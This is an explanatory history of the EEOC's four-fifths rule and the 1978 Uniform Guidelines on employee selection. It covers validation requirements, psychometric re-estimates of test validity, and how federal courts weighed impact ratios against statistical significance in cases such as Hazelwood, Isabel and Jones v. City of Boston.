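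Employers had to compare men with women and racial groups with one another, but not Black women with white men. The EEOC and its partner agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure that passed both comparisons was unlikely to exclude a subgroup. That may often be true, but a procedure can pass both and still exclude one. Suppose 40 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 white men and 40 white women apply, and an employer hires 20 Black men, 20 white women and nobody else. Both races and both sexes have a selection rate of 25 percent, so both ratios are 1.00, even though the employer hired no Black women. The agencies did warn that an apparent exclusion of this kind might suggest discrimination.

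### The exceptions in section 4D

The rest of EEOC section 4D allows exceptions to the four-fifths ratio in both directions. A difference in selection rates that passes the four-fifths test may still be adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". This matters most for large employers. A company that hires 60 percent of 8,000 white applicants and 50 percent of 4,000 Black applicants has a ratio of 0.83, but it hired 400 fewer Black applicants than it would have at the white rate, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The section does not define practical significance, so the employer cannot be sure in advance whether a shortfall of 400 would count.

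A passing ratio may also fail to protect an employer whose actions have disproportionately discouraged applicants from a particular group. In their introduction, the agencies gave the example of an employer whose reputation leads people to believe that applying would be futile. The employer in the earlier example hired 12 of 40 Black applicants. If 15 of the 28 it rejected had never applied, it would have hired 12 of 25, or 48 percent, and its ratio would have risen from 0.50 to 0.80 without one more Black hire. The 1979 guidance added that people who voluntarily withdraw no longer count as applicants, so the ratio depends partly on when and why people leave.

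Recruitment can distort the ratio in the other direction. Suppose an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 20 of 40 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.83. It then recruits in neighborhoods it used to ignore, attracts 40 more Black applicants with less experience, and hires 10 of them. Its total is now 30 of 80 Black applicants, and its ratio falls to 0.63 even though it employs more Black workers. Section 4D's exception for special recruiting covers this situation. California's committee had written a similar exception in 1972 for employers that recruited minority workers from among the long-term unemployed.

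Another exception covers differences that are "based on small numbers and are not statistically significant". If the white selection rate is 60 percent and only five Black people apply, a single decision determines the result, because hiring two of them gives a ratio of 0.67 and hiring three gives 1.00. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at the effect of the same procedure elsewhere. The exception requires both small numbers and a lack of statistical significance, so it might not help the employer with 19 Black hires, depending on whether 40 applicants is considered a small number.

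If an employer did not keep the required data, the agencies could still infer adverse impact when it employed fewer members of a group than the relevant labor market would suggest.

The agencies planned to use these exceptions sparingly. They wrote in 1979 that the determination was "not purely arithmetic", but also that they would normally use only the 80 percent rule unless an employer made large numbers of selections. Investigators would usually not calculate statistical significance, which California had required in every case. The agencies themselves had taken an early step toward making the figure a firmer standard, only months after adopting the guidelines.

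### Why the line mattered

Section 4D limits what can be concluded from a low ratio, but under section 3A any selection procedure with an adverse impact is considered discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or met a narrow set of alternative conditions. An employer whose procedures have no adverse impact has no duty under the guidelines to validate them, as the agencies confirmed in 1979. The 80 percent figure was meant to direct investigators' attention, but employers could therefore also use it to judge when they would need evidence that their tests worked.

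That evidence was expensive and hard to produce. William Enneis, the psychologist who was the main drafter of the EEOC's 1970 guidelines, testified in the 1970s that he knew of only three or four studies comparing test scores with job performance that met all the guidelines' requirements. The only one whose price he knew, a study of about 200 bus drivers, had cost roughly $400,000. Industrial psychologists estimated in 1975 that only 200 to 300 people in the country were both qualified and available to do such work. The psychologists would have preferred employers to validate every test, but with so few specialists, they too wanted a clear threshold for deciding which tests to validate first.

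In their introduction, the agencies explained that an employer could usually avoid the guidelines by using procedures without adverse impact, and that an employer whose procedure had such an impact could modify or drop it instead of validating it. This preserved the incentive Blackmun had warned of in *Albemarle*, which applied to good tests as well as useless ones. An employer that ignored a ratio below 80 percent risked a federal lawsuit or, if it was a contractor, the loss of its government business.

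The duty to validate took effect at a single cutoff, 80 percent, instead of increasing gradually as the ratio fell. In the agencies' example, an employer that hired 19 of the 40 Black applicants would generally have had to validate its procedure, while one that hired 20 would not.

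## 1978–2025: Validation rules that stayed fixed while testing science changed

An employer whose test fell below the 80 percent line could drop the test, use the scores differently or validate it. Validation takes up most of the Uniform Guidelines. The agencies' 1978 validation rules were still in place in 2025, although by then psychologists had changed their minds about how to judge a test and how well some of the most popular tests work.

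### Three ways to validate a test

The agencies accepted three kinds of study, described in section 5 of the guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). Suppose a city uses an exam to choose police sergeants. In a criterion-related study, the city shows statistically that people with higher scores perform better as sergeants. In a content study, the city shows that the exam is a representative sample of the job, perhaps because candidates must correct a flawed arrest report, as sergeants do. In a construct study, the city identifies a trait that good sergeants need, such as leadership, and shows that the exam measures it.

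A content study requires no data on how people perform after promotion, so it suits employers with few staff. But the EEOC and its partner agencies confined it to fairly concrete skills. In their 1978 introduction, they accepted a content study for a secretary's typing test but not for a test of the secretary's judgment, a mental process that is hard to sample. A test of judgment needed a construct study, which usually required criterion-related research as well.

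For a criterion-related study, the city decides which parts of a sergeant's work matter and how to measure them, often by asking supervisors for ratings. It then needs a sample of people with both test scores and ratings. In a predictive study, the city tests candidates, promotes some of them and rates their work later. A concurrent study is quicker because the city tests its current sergeants and compares their scores with their present performance. In either case, the city calculates the correlation between scores and ratings and checks whether the correlation is statistically significant, usually at the 5 percent level, as in Albemarle's study.

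A correlation of 0.30 between scores and job performance is typical of a useful test. If both follow a bell curve, a candidate who outscores 84 percent of the others can be expected to outperform about 62 percent of them. The test helps the city predict who will perform well, but many high scorers will still be average sergeants.

The employer also had to document the study. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, counted 34 "essential" items for the report on a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. A report that omitted one without a good reason was incomplete. The office was arguing that the guidelines are unlawful, and it counted easy and hard items alike. Several of its examples, such as the average and spread of the scores, belong in any competent statistical report. But few personnel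 offices could have written such a report unaided, and the count excludes the separate technical standards for carrying out the study. One popular guide to the rules ran to 192 pages.

### Validity generalization

In 1978, psychologists had some reason to want a separate study from each employer. Studies of the same test in similar jobs often gave different results, which suggested that a test could be valid at one company but not at another. The agencies therefore let an employer rely on someone else's criterion-related study only under strict conditions. Job analyses had to show that workers in both places did substantially the same work, and the study normally had to examine whether the test was fair to each major group in that employer's labor market.

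Frank Schmidt and John Hunter had argued in 1977 that much of the variation between studies came instead from small samples and other statistical flaws, and that the tests worked about equally well in many settings. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.25 with performance at every company in an industry, and each company studies 50 employees. With a sample that small, a correlation must be about 0.28 to be statistically significant. More than half the companies would therefore fail to validate the test, even though it worked equally well at all of them.

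Schmidt and Hunter's solution was to pool the studies and correct the average for known sources of error. This approach, validity generalization, challenged the premise that an employer needs evidence from its own workplace. If hundreds of studies showed that tests of general cognitive ability (reasoning with words, numbers and shapes) predicted performance in most jobs, one more study of 50 people would add little. In an influential 1998 summary, Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between such tests and job performance at 0.51.

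In the guidelines, the agencies promised to evaluate new validation strategies "as they become accepted by the psychological profession", which might have accommodated changes in testing science. But the guidelines did not specify who would do the evaluating or set a date for it, unlike California's AI law, which provides for a yearly review.

The Labor Department's contract compliance office never accepted validity generalization, despite pressure from employment lawyers. Richard Fischer, the office's first expert on psychological measurement, explains why in *The Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures* (2018). The department had adopted the guidelines through formal rulemaking, so the office could enforce them as binding rules against federal contractors, which the EEOC could not do against employers in general. By Fischer's account, the office also had no authority to depart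 from the text. The clause on new strategies arguably gave it some, but to use the clause, the office would have had to decide without the other agencies that the profession had reached agreement.

Fischer also defends the office's position on the merits, objecting that validity generalization would automatically make every cognitive test valid. This is a fair worry about how employers might use the theory, but the theory itself is a claim about evidence, and later research tested it.

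### One kind of validity

The professional standards were changing too. The agencies had said that their validation rules were meant to be consistent with generally accepted standards, such as the 1974 testing standards published by the American Psychological Association and two other bodies. Those bodies issued new editions in 1985, 1999 and 2014. By 1999 they had stopped dividing validity into three types and treated it as a single question of how well all the available evidence supported a particular use of a test's scores. Content, correlations with performance and theories about traits had become sources of evidence to combine.

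The guidelines, by contrast, had separate requirements for each type of study. According to Fischer, an employer could use several methods but had to satisfy the requirements for at least one of them. A city with a reasonable content study of its sergeants' exam and a promising but small correlation study might convince a psychologist by combining the two, yet fail under the guidelines because neither study met the requirements for its type.

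This conflict took time to develop. The agencies had acknowledged in 1978 that the three methods could overlap. In April 1985, eight years after Schmidt and Hunter's first paper, the chair and the executive officer of the American Psychological Association's testing committee wrote to the EEOC that the new standards and the guidelines "are not in conflict", and that they saw no compelling technical reason for a revision. *Statement on Behalf of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, Inc*, Patrick Patterson's congressional testimony in defence of the guidelines, quotes the letter. Patterson was an advocate, but the opinion was the psychologists' own.

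The provisions on construct validity studies became the most outdated. *Technical standards for construct validity studies*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes the method as "relatively new" and notes a lack of substantial literature on its use in employment. The agencies therefore wrote some of the rules to apply only "until such time as professional literature provides more guidance". That wording was still in the 2016 edition. This is strong evidence of rigidity, because the drafters had stated when the rules should change, and nobody changed them after decades of further research.

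### The re-estimate of 2022

Later research complicates the case against the old text. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that psychologists had been overestimating how well their tests predicted job performance because of an error in how they corrected for "range restriction".

An employer can compare test scores with performance only among people who hold the job. If it hired only the top half of applicants on a test, everyone in its study will have fairly high scores. The test will then seem to matter less than it does, much as height seems to matter less among professional basketball players than in the general population. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between scores and performance upward. Sackett and colleagues calculate that this correction can raise the correlation by about two-thirds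 when an employer has hired the top half on the test itself.

But about 80 percent of the pooled studies were concurrent, meaning that they tested existing employees. Most of these employees had been chosen by some other method, such as an interview, so their test scores still covered nearly the full range, and the proper correction was generally under 10 percent. Earlier researchers had applied the large correction from the predictive studies to every study.

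*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new estimates side by side, along with the difference between white and Black test-takers' average scores, in standard deviations. Larger differences generally produce lower impact ratios.

| Selection method | Correlation with job performance, 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | White–Black score difference |
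|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

On the 1998 estimate, an applicant who outscored 84 percent of the others on a cognitive test could be expected to outperform about 70 percent of them at work. On the 2022 estimate, the figure is about 62 percent. The studies behind the 1998 estimate were at least 50 years old, and many concerned manufacturing jobs. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which covers 153 samples and 40,740 people from the current century, reports a correlation of 0.22, which lowers the figure to about 59 percent.

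The psychologists In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth reject the lower estimates, arguing that range restriction can be substantial in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can be, but only if the employer originally hired people by a method very similar to the test and took no more than about one applicant in ten. They consider it implausible that the average study met both conditions. They also limit their conclusion to overall job performance, and still regard cognitive ability as the best available predictor of success in long, expensive training.

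If the agencies had rewritten the guidelines around validity generalization in the late 1990s, they might have relied on the 0.51 estimate to presume cognitive tests valid almost everywhere. Those tests also had the largest racial gap in the table. About two decades later, psychologists cut the estimate by two-fifths. The agencies avoided this mistake only because nobody had managed to change the guidelines.

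The lower estimates still do not justify the old preference for local studies, because a weaker relationship is harder to detect. In the newer data, the average correlation before any correction is 0.16. If that were the true figure at a company, a study of 50 employees would find a statistically significant result only about one time in five. The company would need roughly 300 employees in the same kind of job to have a four-in-five chance. Local evidence still has some value, because Sackett and colleagues estimate that the validity of cognitive tests ranges from about 0.13 to 0.49 across the middle 80 percent of settings. But many employers are too small to learn where they fall in that range.

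The re-estimate also affects the search for less exclusionary alternatives. Sackett and colleagues compared a combination of six selection methods with the same combination minus the cognitive test. With the old estimates, dropping the test reduced the overall correlation with performance from 0.66 to 0.46. With the new ones, the correlation fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. By 2023, research gave much weaker support than it had in 2000 to an employer's claim that it could not do without its cognitive test.

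### Why nobody revised the text

Calls for revision began within four years of the guidelines' adoption. In 1982, GAO, Congress's audit agency, responded to public criticism from users with a report titled *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures Should Be Reviewed and Revised*. The EEOC asked for comments on the record-keeping rules in August 1983, and in July 1984 it voted to have its staff review the guidelines in full.

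Clarence Thomas, then the EEOC's chairman and later a Supreme Court justice, wanted to go further. In a statement published in August 1985, he called the guidelines a "fundamentally flawed approach", and he planned to put major changes to a vote the following February. He objected that the guidelines used a mechanical statistical rule to define discrimination and assumed that employers who didn't discriminate would hire every group at the same rate. He also questioned when, if ever, Title VII required employers to validate their tests, and suggested that employers might no longer have to record applicants' race and sex.

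Patterson told a House subcommittee that these proposals would "strike at the heart of Title VII itself", because adverse impact would be very hard to detect without the records. The Legal Defense Fund had offered the EEOC its help and then requested the drafts under freedom-of-information law, but the agency withheld 111 pages. Patterson wanted the EEOC to hold an open review, as the agencies had in 1977 and 1978. Civil-rights lawyers had good reason to fear a revision, because the official leading it was questioning the basic duty to validate, and even a sensible technical update could have opened the way to weakening that duty.

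Employers had reasons to disagree about revising the rules. A company that had already paid for a validation study could lose its investment if the rules changed, while one that wanted to buy a standard cognitive test and use it immediately had much to gain from validity generalization. Large companies with their own psychologists could also manage paperwork that would overwhelm a small firm. These differences may have weakened business pressure for any particular revision.

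The text of the guidelines did not change. Daniel (2001) argues in *Separating Law and Professional Practice From Politics* that political conflict blocked revision in the 1980s and 1990s and could do so again. The dispute over Thomas's plans supports this, but political conflict is probably not the whole explanation. The psychologists' 1985 letter shows that the technical case for revision was still weak when the political fight was at its height. The guidelines also belonged to several agencies, which had needed about five years to agree on them. No agency could change the shared text alone, so any one of them could block revision by refusing to renegotiate.

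The outdated guidelines misled some people who relied on them. They told employers to look for less exclusionary alternatives, but in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress required plaintiffs to prove that one existed. Fischer cites a law firm's information sheet from 2008 and a practitioners' guide from 2016 that still told employers the search was their responsibility. Looking for alternatives is good practice, but the guidelines no longer matched the law on who had the burden of proof. Daniel advised managers to follow new research and court decisions instead of relying on the guidelines alone. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, reviewed other areas where research had advanced, including how to set pass marks and how to check whether the same score predicts the same performance in different groups.

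### How courts used an old text

Judges had more freedom than the Labor Department's investigators, because the guidelines did not bind them. In *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), a case about New York City's police exam, a federal appeals court declined to strictly apply the guidelines' distinction between content and construct studies. It reasoned that almost any ability can be described as a trait, so a strict reading would rule out content studies for many ordinary tests. The court treated the guidelines as expert opinion that deserved deference and caution.

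Courts gave validity generalization a mixed reception. In *Pegues v. Mississippi State Employment Service* (1980), a trial judge rejected the argument that a test's validity is specific to one location, so Fischer's claim that no federal court has ever accepted the theory is too strong. In *EEOC v. Atlas Paper Box* (1989), an appeals court refused to let an employer rely on the theory when its expert had not studied the jobs in question.

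Courts could also keep up with the science through expert witnesses, who were free to cite current professional standards. In *Gulino v. Board of Education* (2015), a federal judge questioned the experts at a hearing about a New York teachers' exam, considered their opinions alongside the 1978 guidelines, and ruled that the exam unlawfully discriminated against Black and Latino applicants. The judge still used the guidelines to structure the inquiry, but treated them as one source of evidence among several.

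This stability helped consultants, who could learn one set of requirements and use it for decades, and employers, who could plan a study knowing roughly what a court would ask. Patterson argued that the guidelines had also pushed employers to examine tests they would otherwise have left alone. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 1982 that many of the testing programs exposed by enforcement "were making no verifiable contribution to productivity". An employer that dropped such a test could improve its hiring as well as its impact ratio.

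A consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces, had set goals for promoting Black officers to sergeant in the Boston Police Department. By 1990 the department had given only one validated exam, according to the First Circuit's *Boston Police Superior Officers Federation v. City of Boston* (1998). Minority officers then challenged the 1991 exam for failing to meet the guidelines, and the parties reached a settlement that placed the department under a court-ordered duty to validate future sergeants' exams under the guidelines.

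Black and Hispanic officers later sued over the sergeants' exams of 2005 and 2008. According to Midpage's case summary, *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), 80 multiple-choice questions counted for 80 percent of the score, and a rating of education and experience counted for the other 20. Cities promoted candidates strictly in order of score, and Black and Hispanic candidates did markedly worse. The trial judge nevertheless found that the exams were valid in content and that the officers had not proved a better alternative was available.

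The First Circuit court of appeals upheld that decision in May 2016 in *Lopez v. City of Lawrence*, in an opinion by Judge Kayatta. It asked only whether the trial judge had clearly erred, which is close to the approach Burger had urged in *Albemarle*. A dissent argued that Boston had relied on a validation report from 1991 and a job analysis from 2000 without showing that they still applied, and that the exams did not test a representative set of a sergeant's critical skills. The guidelines could not settle either point, because they say there are "no absolutes" in deciding when a study is out of date and give no figure for how much of a job a test must cover.

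In November 2015, another federal judge reached the opposite result on Boston's 2008 exam for police lieutenants. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Smith v. City of Boston* reports that the court found the exam insufficiently job-related. After the city won *Lopez*, it asked the judge to reconsider. Maatman and Califano (2017) report that the judge stood by the decision, noting that the appeals court had not forbidden the guidelines' representative-sample test and that the guidelines still deserved "an appropriate degree of deference". The two cases involved different ranks and evidence, but 38 years after the agencies set the rules, Boston had successfully defended its sergeants' exams and lost on its lieutenants' exam under the same text.

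## 1977–2016: Courts set the four-fifths rule against statistical significance

An employer has to defend a test in court only if the plaintiff first shows that the test excludes a group at a substantially higher rate. The four-fifths rule measures how large the gap between two groups is. In 1977, a year before the agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines, the Supreme Court endorsed statistical significance, which measures how easily chance could have produced the gap. The two measures often lead to different conclusions, and for nearly forty years judges had to decide which mattered.

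### Two or three standard deviations

The Court's measure comes from a criminal case, *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). A grand jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, had indicted Rodrigo Partida for burglary, and he argued that the county had kept Mexican Americans off its grand juries. The U.S. Supreme Court compared the county's population, which was 79.1 percent Mexican American, with the 870 people officials had summoned for grand jury service over 11 years. A random draw would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans, but the officials had summoned 339.

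Random draws rarely match their expected number exactly, so the Court used the standard deviation, which measures how far they usually stray from it. For a draw like this one, it is the square root of three numbers multiplied together: the sample size, the group's share of the population and everyone else's share. Here that is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12 people, so the shortfall of 349 was about 29 standard deviations. Justice Harry Blackmun added in a footnote that "for such large samples", a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random.

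"Two or three" standard deviations is a wide range. Chance alone produces a gap of at least two about once in 22 draws, and a gap of at least three about once in 370. Blackmun did not have to choose between them, because the gap in his case was 29, far above both.

Three months later, the U.S. Supreme Court brought the measure into employment law in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The federal government had sued a suburban school district near St. Louis. The district hired 405 teachers in the first two school years after Title VII began to cover it, and 15 of them were Black. The government compared this with the whole St. Louis area, where 15.4 percent of teachers were Black. That made the expected number of Black hires about 62, and the district fell short by more than six standard deviations. The district wanted to leave out the city of St. Louis, which was trying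 to keep its teaching staff half Black. Without the city, 5.7 percent of the area's teachers were Black, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations.

The Court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide which labor market was the right one. Justice Potter Stewart cautioned that the Court did not mean to suggest "that precise calculations of statistical significance are necessary".

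Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, cited a law clerk's estimate that chance would produce such a disparity only about 5 percent of the time, even on the district's own figures. *What Happened in Hazelwood* (Meier, Sacks and Zabell, 1984) shows how much that estimate depends on the method. The probability of a shortfall this large is 4.6 percent, but it rises to about 8.4 percent if equally large surpluses also count, as they do in the usual test. With the same 15 teachers, the probability can therefore be above or below 5 percent depending on a choice of method unrelated to the school district.

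These probabilities are also easy to misread. They describe how often chance alone would produce a gap of a given size, not how likely it is that chance caused the gap. The Third Circuit confused the two in *Stagi v. National Railroad Passenger Corp* (2010) when it wrote that a 5 percent result means "there is only a five percent chance that the disparity is random". Meier and colleagues illustrate the error with a smudged fingerprint that matches one person in 10,000. In a city of a million, about 100 people match it, so without other evidence, any one of them is 99 percent likely to be innocent.

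### Comparing two selection rates

In *Castaneda* and *Hazelwood*, the Court compared one group's numbers with its share of an outside population. When an employer gives the same test to two groups, both selection rates vary by chance, so the calculation has to include both sample sizes:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, p is the selection rate for everyone combined, and z is the gap between the two rates in standard deviations. Statisticians usually call a gap significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5 percent of the time.

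Raghavan and Kim give the example of firms that select 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women. If 10 men and 10 women apply, the combined selection rate is 25 percent and the formula's denominator is √[0.25 × 0.75 × (1/10 + 1/10)], or 0.19. Dividing the gap of 0.10 between the two rates by 0.19 gives about half a standard deviation. The table repeats the calculation for larger firms and for an employer that selects nearly everyone.

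| Selection rates | Applicants in each group | Impact ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 10 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 30% and 20% | 100 | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| 30% and 20% | 1,000 | 0.67 | 5.2 |
| 90% and 86% | 2,000 | 0.96 | 3.9 |

All three firms that hired 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women fail the four-fifths rule by the same margin. But the smallest hired only three men and two women, so with one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed because its hiring rate for men was too low. At these rates, the gap becomes statistically significant only when about 145 people from each group apply.

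The employer with rates of 90 and 86 percent easily passes the four-fifths rule, although chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 10,000 times. Its z is high because it has 2,000 applicants in each group. With 200 in each, the same rates would give a z of about 1.2.

As the railroad's conviction bar in *Green* showed, the impact ratio also depends on whether one counts passes or failures. If 98 percent of one group and 99.5 percent of another pass a test, the ratio of the passing rates is 0.98, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the failure rates are 2 and 0.5 percent, a ratio of 0.25. The reversal can also happen at more ordinary rates. Meier and colleagues give an example with passing rates of 70 and 80 percent, a ratio of 0.875, and failure rates of 30 and 20 percent, a ratio of 0.67. The formula for z gives the same answer either way, because the difference between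 the two rates stays the same.

The problem arises wherever people judge a system by a success rate close to 100 percent. An AI safeguard that blocks 98 percent of dangerous requests sounds nearly as good as one that blocks 99.5 percent, but it lets through four times as many.

### Early criticism of the ratio

Critics attacked the four-fifths rule almost immediately. In 1978, the legal scholar Elaine Shoben wrote in the Harvard Law Review that the rule "should be abandoned altogether" and that a test of statistical significance would fix its flaws.

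A year later, *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* (1979), in the journal Management Science, calculated how often the bare ratio would find a disparity where none exists or miss a real one, assuming various true passing rates for two or three groups. Both errors were common in many situations.

When few people take a test, the four-fifths rule can easily give the wrong result. Suppose 50 people from each of two groups take a test, and everyone has a 50 percent chance of passing. By chance alone, one group's passing rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about one time in four. If the groups' true passing rates are instead 60 and 45 percent, a ratio of 0.75, the observed ratio will still be 0.80 or higher more than one time in three. False alarms become more frequent with more groups, because the rule compares each group with the one that has the highest passing rate, which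 may be highest only by luck.

Roth, Bobko and Switzer, who simulated the rule's behavior by computer in 2006, also warned about false alarms.

Section 4D's exception for small numbers did not fully solve the problem, because an employer that checked only its ratio could not tell a false alarm from a real disparity.

### Watson, Wards Cove and the 1991 act

Federal appeals courts were slow to accept the four-fifths rule. In *Fudge v. City of Providence Fire Department* (1985), the First Circuit called the rule "not an accurate test of discriminatory impact" and refused to let plaintiffs rely on it because the sample was small. The same year, the Ninth Circuit noted in *Clady v. County of Los Angeles* that courts and commentators had sharply criticized the rule.

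The Supreme Court addressed the rule in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), which involved a bank whose supervisors made promotions using their own judgment instead of a test. The justices agreed that employees could challenge such decisions under the disparate impact doctrine. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of them, said the statistics in these cases must be "sufficiently substantial" to suggest that the practice caused the exclusion. In a footnote, she said the four-fifths standard had drawn technical criticism and "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". She also declined to make any particular number of standard deviations decisive.

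In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made disparate impact cases much harder to win. Nonwhite workers at Alaskan salmon canneries had shown that they filled most of the unskilled jobs, while white workers held most of the better-paid ones. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this comparison proved little. The workers had to compare the people in the better jobs with the people qualified for those jobs, and identify the particular practice that caused any disparity. An employer now had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the workers had to persuade the judge that the justification was inadequate.

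Congress reversed that last change in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which put disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time. The employer must again prove its business justification. The act also lets plaintiffs challenge an employer's whole decision process when its parts are inseparable.

The act sets out in detail who must prove what, but it doesn't define how large a disparate impact must be. It mentions neither 80 percent nor any number of standard deviations, so Congress left the choice of threshold to the courts. When the First Circuit later looked up "disparate" in the dictionary, it found both "markedly distinct" and "different".

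### Memphis, Amtrak and Boston

In *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), the Sixth Circuit considered whether meeting the four-fifths rule protects an employer. In July 2000, 63 Black and 57 white police sergeants took a written test for promotion to lieutenant. The city's consultant set the pass mark at 70, found that the results violated the rule, and lowered the mark to 66. According to the opinion in *Johnson v. City of Memphis*, another case about the city's police promotions, 66 was the score needed to satisfy the rule.

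At the new mark, 47 Black sergeants (75 percent) and 51 white sergeants (89 percent) passed. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.83, so the city had met the four-fifths rule. But the formula puts the gap at about 2.1 standard deviations, and an expert for four Black sergeants who had failed testified that the gap was statistically significant.

The city argued that a passing ratio ruled out adverse impact. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, over one judge's dissent, reasoning that other statistics may still be evidence of adverse impact even when the ratio is not. The city then had to justify the pass mark, which the trial judge called "nothing more than an arbitrary decision". It had chosen 66 to fit the ratio and had no reason for the number related to a lieutenant's work. One sergeant who passed only because of the lower mark and extra credit for faulty questions finished second overall after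 the city added the other parts of the process.

The Sixth Circuit cited *Wards Cove* for the employer's burden of production, even though Congress had replaced that burden with a burden of proof 14 years earlier.

In *Stagi*, the Third Circuit considered an Amtrak rule that barred union employees from applying for management jobs until they had spent a year in their current position. Two women lost their management jobs in a 2002 restructuring and returned to union work. The rule then kept them from applying for vacancies, including some jobs they had held or supervised. The trial judge relied on the 80 percent rule, citing the "great deference" that *Griggs* gave to EEOC guidelines, and dismissed the case because the women's evidence lacked both statistical and practical significance.

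The Third Circuit reversed in what it called "a close call". It said the guidelines deserved only as much weight as their reasoning justified, and that the 80 percent rule had not been persuasive as a requirement for a prima facie case. A probability of 5 percent or less, or a gap of two to three standard deviations, would "typically be sufficient". The decision was unpublished, so it did not bind later panels, but other courts cited it.

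The two measures conflicted most clearly in *Jones v. City of Boston*, which the First Circuit decided in 2014. The Boston Police Department had begun annual drug tests of its officers' hair in 1999. The court reported that over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets (1.3 percent) were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white officers and cadets (0.3 percent). Ten Black plaintiffs, most of whom had lost their jobs, denied using cocaine and argued that the test gave false positives for types of hair common among Black people.

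The officers' pass rates give an impact ratio of 0.99, but Black officers failed almost five times as often. The trial judge used pass rates, because the guidelines refer to selection rates, and ruled for the department. Califano and Kappelman (2012), writing on a law firm's blog, drew the lesson for employers that "viewing the same data from a different perspective may yield a more favorable outcome".

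The First Circuit reversed in 2014. It described a hypothetical department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers that fires 90 of the Black officers and none of the white ones. Since 82 percent of the Black officers and 100 percent of the white officers keep their jobs, the department passes the four-fifths rule. Comparing firing rates instead would catch this case, but it would also find adverse impact if the department fired a single Black officer and no white ones.

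The department had also argued that a disparity should have to be practically significant, meaning large enough to matter. The court saw some sense in this, since a coin that lands on tails 50.1 percent of the time in a million flips shows a statistically significant bias that hardly anyone would care about. But the court knew of no accepted way to measure practical significance and doubted that any single number could. The same small increase might be tolerable in a drug's mild side effects but not in deaths, and losing a career over a drug test is worse than losing points on one part of a promotion exam. The court held that the gap in Boston, 7.14 standard deviations, was enough to establish a prima facie case.

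That did not decide the lawsuit. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016), the First Circuit found that the hair test was job-related, because more than 98 percent of the officers had tested negative and nobody disputed those results. But the court also found that a jury could conclude that the department had refused a less discriminatory alternative, which was to give the few officers whose hair tested positive urine tests before punishing them.

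### What hardened

The four-fifths ratio never became the legal test, but it remained influential. The First Circuit called it an "appropriate benchmark" in a 1998 case about a consent decree, and the Ninth Circuit applied it in 2002. The Supreme Court again cited it as a rule of thumb in *Ricci v. DeStefano* in 2009. Califano and Kappelman told employers in 2012 that courts in the First Circuit used the rule, less than two years before that circuit refused to treat it as decisive. Part of its appeal is that a personnel manager can calculate it in seconds, while a significance test raises questions about method that may require an expert.

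Courts came to treat the threshold for statistical significance as a firmer rule than the four-fifths ratio. By 2014, the First Circuit could cite six other federal appeals courts that used a threshold of about 5 percent or two standard deviations, or a range that began there. Much of this practice goes back to Blackmun's footnote about grand juries, which described what a social scientist would find suspicious in a large sample. The Third Circuit introduced the footnote with the words "As a legal matter". When the First Circuit quoted it in *Jones*, it left out the phrase about large samples. The omission did no harm in *Jones*, which involved 15,000 drug tests, but it shows how courts can drop the qualifications from a working guide as they repeat it.

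The 5 percent line is arbitrary too. Meier and colleagues report that statisticians did not agree on which level of significance was critical, or even on how to use significance levels. Boston's yearly results fell on both sides of the line. In 2003, 6 of 529 Black officers and 3 of 1,260 white officers tested positive, a gap of 2.01 standard deviations. In 2006, 5 of 522 Black officers and 2 of 1,289 white officers did, a gap of 1.95. Only the 2003 result was significant at the usual cutoff of 1.96, although the relative difference between the groups was larger in 2006.

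Judges have differed over how to treat such close results. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), Black candidates passed a written promotion exam at 87 percent of the white rate, a gap of 2.68 standard deviations. The Second Circuit found no disparate impact, citing the 87 percent ratio and the fact that the gap would not have been significant if two more of the 64 Black candidates had passed. In Memphis, one more Black sergeant would have reduced the gap to about 1.9 standard deviations, but the Sixth Circuit accepted the evidence. In a 1980 case about a sheet metal workers' apprenticeship program, the result was 2.9 percent against a standard of 2.5 percent. The trial judge reasoned that so precise a standard was not essential and relied on other evidence to find a prima facie case.

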